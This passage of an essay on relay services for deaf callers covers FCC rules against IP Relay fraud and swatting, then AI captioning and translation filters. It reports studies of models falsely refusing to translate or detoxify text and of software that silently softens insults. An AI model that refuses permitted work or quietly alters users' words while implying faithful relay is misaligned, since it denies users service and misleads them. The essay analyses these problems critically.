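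Strict relay and per-minute payment both contributed to the fraud. The rules forbade operators to act on what they heard, and the fund paid their employer for every minute they relayed, so the company had little financial reason to find out who was calling.

### Closing the gaps

In February 2012, a month before the government joined the suit, the FCC again asked, in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks To Refresh the Record* (2012), whether operators should be able to refuse fraudulent calls or warn merchants. It took the position that calls other than legitimate relay calls "are not entitled to these transparency and confidentiality protections". Strauss, by then an FCC official, signed the notice.

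The next rule, in June, also dealt with identity. According to the Federal Register (2012), swindlers had been making calls for long periods while companies were supposedly still verifying who they were. The FCC therefore barred IP Relay companies from handling a new user's calls before verifying the user, except calls to 911. Consumer groups accepted this but wanted companies to finish their checks within 72 hours. The FCC declined to set a limit because companies that wanted new customers already had a reason to be quick.

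Hoaxers then exploited the 911 exception. They used unverified accounts to report false emergencies and send armed police to strangers' homes, a practice known as swatting. The FCC's *Misuse of Internet Protocol (IP) Relay Service* (2014) suspended for one year the duty to handle 911 calls from unverified users. The Benton Institute's *FCC Extends Waiver Regarding IP Relay Service* reports that the agency extended the suspension in 2015 until it could decide on a permanent rule. Verified users could still reach 911 through relay.

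The FCC reasoned that people in an emergency use a device they know, so a brand-new user was unlikely to need IP Relay for a real emergency. It cited a 2011 survey in which 82.8% of respondents said being able to call 911 on their usual device was very important. The survey is reasonable evidence about habits, but the FCC's reasoning does not account for a deaf person who has just registered and has no other way to call.

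IP Relay companies still verify names and addresses by any reasonable method, according to the FCC's January 2026 proposal. Video relay users face stricter checks, including a central database that confirms their identity. The FCC is now applying similar reasoning to ordinary telephone companies. It says some of them do too little to know their customers, which lets more illegal calls through.

With identity checks, operators still had to use some judgment, because the 2013 order on video relay told companies to have interpreters end calls that did not seem legitimate. A verified user can still threaten a receptionist, but the checks make it easier for the police to find that user afterward, using call records that contain none of the conversation.

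### Masked words and softened translations

AI services can change offensive language automatically. Google Cloud's speech recognition has an optional filter that keeps the first letter of a swear word and replaces the rest with asterisks. Microsoft's can mask swear words, remove them or leave them unchanged, and its documentation has listed masking as the default for transcribing batches of recordings. Amazon's translation service can replace any rude word or phrase with the same five symbols.

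If the receptionist calls the patient "a damn nuisance", a caption that masks "damn" with asterisks at least shows the patient that the receptionist swore, while leaving the word out makes the receptionist sound milder. Masking works even worse when a synthetic voice speaks for the patient, because the voice cannot pronounce asterisks and has to beep or skip the word.

Some filters are meant to keep a translation faithful. SeamlessM4T, a speech translation system that Meta released in 2023, checked its translations for offensive words that had no basis in the original. If it found one, it translated the sentence again with that word blocked.

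*Omnilingual MT* (2026) measured how often four translation systems added offensive language across 207 languages. Its detector flagged fewer than 1.5% of each system's translations. The paper concludes that the systems reliably preserve how offensive the original was, but a test for added offense would not flag a translation that softened an insult.

Other researchers try to preserve offensive meaning in translation. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) proposes a method for translating offensive expressions from Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore, with people checking the results. It warns that insults that depend on context may still get lost. A remark such as "Told you twice already" can be insulting in context but contains no offensive word, so a profanity check would not detect its omission.

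### How often models refuse

A language model may also refuse to translate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that models with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic text. A model with further training in translation refused less often than Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose model, in every language tested. A company that builds a calling app can therefore avoid some refusals by choosing a model that refuses less often.

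Models sometimes refuse even to make hateful text less hateful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on this task with three collections of English posts. Refusal rates ran from 2.7% to 16.9% on one collection and from 3.7% to 20.1% on another. The third produced the most refusals, up to 32.5% for Mixtral. The paper suggests that the many names for social groups in the third collection led models to overestimate the harm.

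Several of those models are old, and the posts were much nastier than most telephone calls. Newer models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 questions to each of four models in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused about 2 of its 3,600 questions (0.06%), and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused about 16 (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. These models were answering questions, not translating, but the result suggests that a test in English could miss refusals that speakers of other languages meet.

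Refusal rates also leave out unannounced changes to a message. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit people's social media posts, then used another model to find and remove refusals before analyzing the results. The second model had instructions not to label an output a refusal if it could pass as a post, even if it moralized. That was sensible for the study, but a relay service that counted refusals this way would record none for software that replaced every insult with a polite sentence.

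### What developers tell their models

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to translate, paraphrase or summarize sensitive text that the user supplied, except for a small class of prohibited material such as sexual content involving minors. Translating text that users supplied usually gives them little they did not already have. On a telephone call, however, a translation can also convey a threat to someone who could not otherwise have understood it.

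Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should tell users what it will not help with, even if it does not explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should not do a worse job while implying that it did its best. An interpreter that followed these rules could decline to voice a threat, but it could not substitute a milder sentence and let the user think the receptionist had heard the original.

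*What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a study of how models paraphrase sensitive text, describes earlier work on content moderation that considered paraphrasing a toxic post preferable to removing it. The writer of a post can see the new version and complain, but a deaf caller cannot hear how the software has changed their words, so on a call paraphrasing is worse than removal unless the software shows the caller the change.

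### Whether software should step in

The best argument for intervention is that software removes a person who might have objected. Each fraudulent IP Relay call needed an operator, who could become suspicious, complain to a supervisor or, like Lyttle, go to court. Software can handle thousands of calls at once without anybody hearing them. The receptionist also has a claim to protection, because a pleasant synthetic voice doesn't make a threat less frightening.

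The argument about scale applies mainly to delegated calls, since a caller who types can hold only one slow conversation at a time. A company can stop its software from composing threats without censoring anything a user wrote.

One argument against intervention is that a hearing patient can swear at the clinic without a company's permission, while a deaf patient whose app refuses may have no other way to make the call that day. Filters are also likely to fail people describing harm done to them. A patient who complains that a nurse used a slur has to repeat the slur, and someone reporting a violent partner has to quote the threats. If names for social groups make models refuse more often, a complaint about discrimination against deaf people could also set off a filter.

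For typed and translated calls, the case against filtering is stronger. Swearing, sexual language and insults should go through, as they do when hearing people call. Direct threats are harder to decide, because a receptionist who answers the call does benefit if the software refuses to say them.

### Refusing openly

A service that won't relay everything can still be honest about it. It could publish a short list of what it refuses. During a call, before relaying any part of a refused sentence, it could tell the patient, "I won't say this sentence. The clinic has not heard it." The software would never substitute its own words, and the patient could then rewrite the sentence, end the call or use another service.

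| On the clinic call | Relay operator | AI that refuses only openly |
|---|---|---|
| The patient swears at the receptionist. | Says it | Says it |
| The patient threatens the receptionist. | Generally has to say it | May tell the patient that it will not say it |
| The patient seems to be paying with a stolen card. | Relays the number | Relays the number, and the company checks who its users are |
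| The patient describes signs of a heart attack. | Relays the words | Relays the words and shows the patient a button to call 911 |
| The patient asks for an appointment on June 31. | Reads out the date | Asks the patient about the date before speaking |

Open refusal still leaves the receptionist hearing silence while the patient reads the notice, and a mistaken refusal interrupts a call that may have been hard to place. A US relay company could not adopt this approach without a change in the rules. An ordinary AI app's refusal would limit what its company helps with, but the patient could still turn to a relay operator, who would generally have to say the sentence.

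With the 911 button, the patient decides whether to call. Software that called for an ambulance on its own might save someone too ill to press a button. But it might also call for one because it misheard a joke, and swatting has shown how dangerous a false report can be.

The software has even less reason to act alone when the patient makes an obvious mistake. A patient who says "June 31" might mean June 30, July 1 or July 31. A strict operator would read out "June 31" and leave the receptionist to ask. The software can ask the patient first, which saves a turn in the conversation and changes nothing the patient said. It should ask only about errors it can check, such as an impossible date or a telephone number with a digit missing. If it also questioned every blunt sentence, it would again be pressing the patient to sound nicer.
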